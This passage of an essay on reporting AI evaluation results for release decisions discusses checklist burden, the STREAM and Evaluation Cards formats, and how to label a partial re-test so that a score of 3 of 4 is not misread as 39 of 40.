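People in a release meeting may have ten other documents to read, and nobody wants to go through 40 rows. This objection is serious because people may leave a tiresome form blank. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of mental effort and make teams enter the same information several times, and that developers haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation. STREAM also acknowledges that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely.

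STREAM provides a three-page template and argues that a common format saves time because people don't have to work out what to include. Evaluation Cards fills in much of the record automatically from existing sources and offers separate views for researchers and policy readers. It also accepts records with missing fields, on the grounds that a partial record is still useful.

That tolerance for blanks makes sense for a public collection, but it is risky for a release decision because people may not notice them. The hypothetical team should refuse to submit the form without the version, the number of cases run, the number passed and the number not run. Software can fill in the dates, attempts and judge for each case. People at the meeting then need only the two-sentence summary, and anyone who doubts it can open the table.

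The software should also insert the numbers into the summary, because copies of the same number can end up different. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and ten interviews, whereas the introduction gives 101,955 and twelve. Those differences hardly matter, but changing "36 not run" to "36 passed" in a release summary would alter the decision.

In August 2026, while OpenAI was still revising its jailbreak test, it called the results "directional rather than definitive". The team could give a similarly short warning by putting "partial re-test, no full result" beside version B's name wherever a score appears. People will sometimes copy the number without the label, so the number should be "3 of 4", never "39 of 40".

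If two sentences seem too long, the team can run the other 36 cases. It might then report the result in one line, such as "Version B passed 37 of 40."
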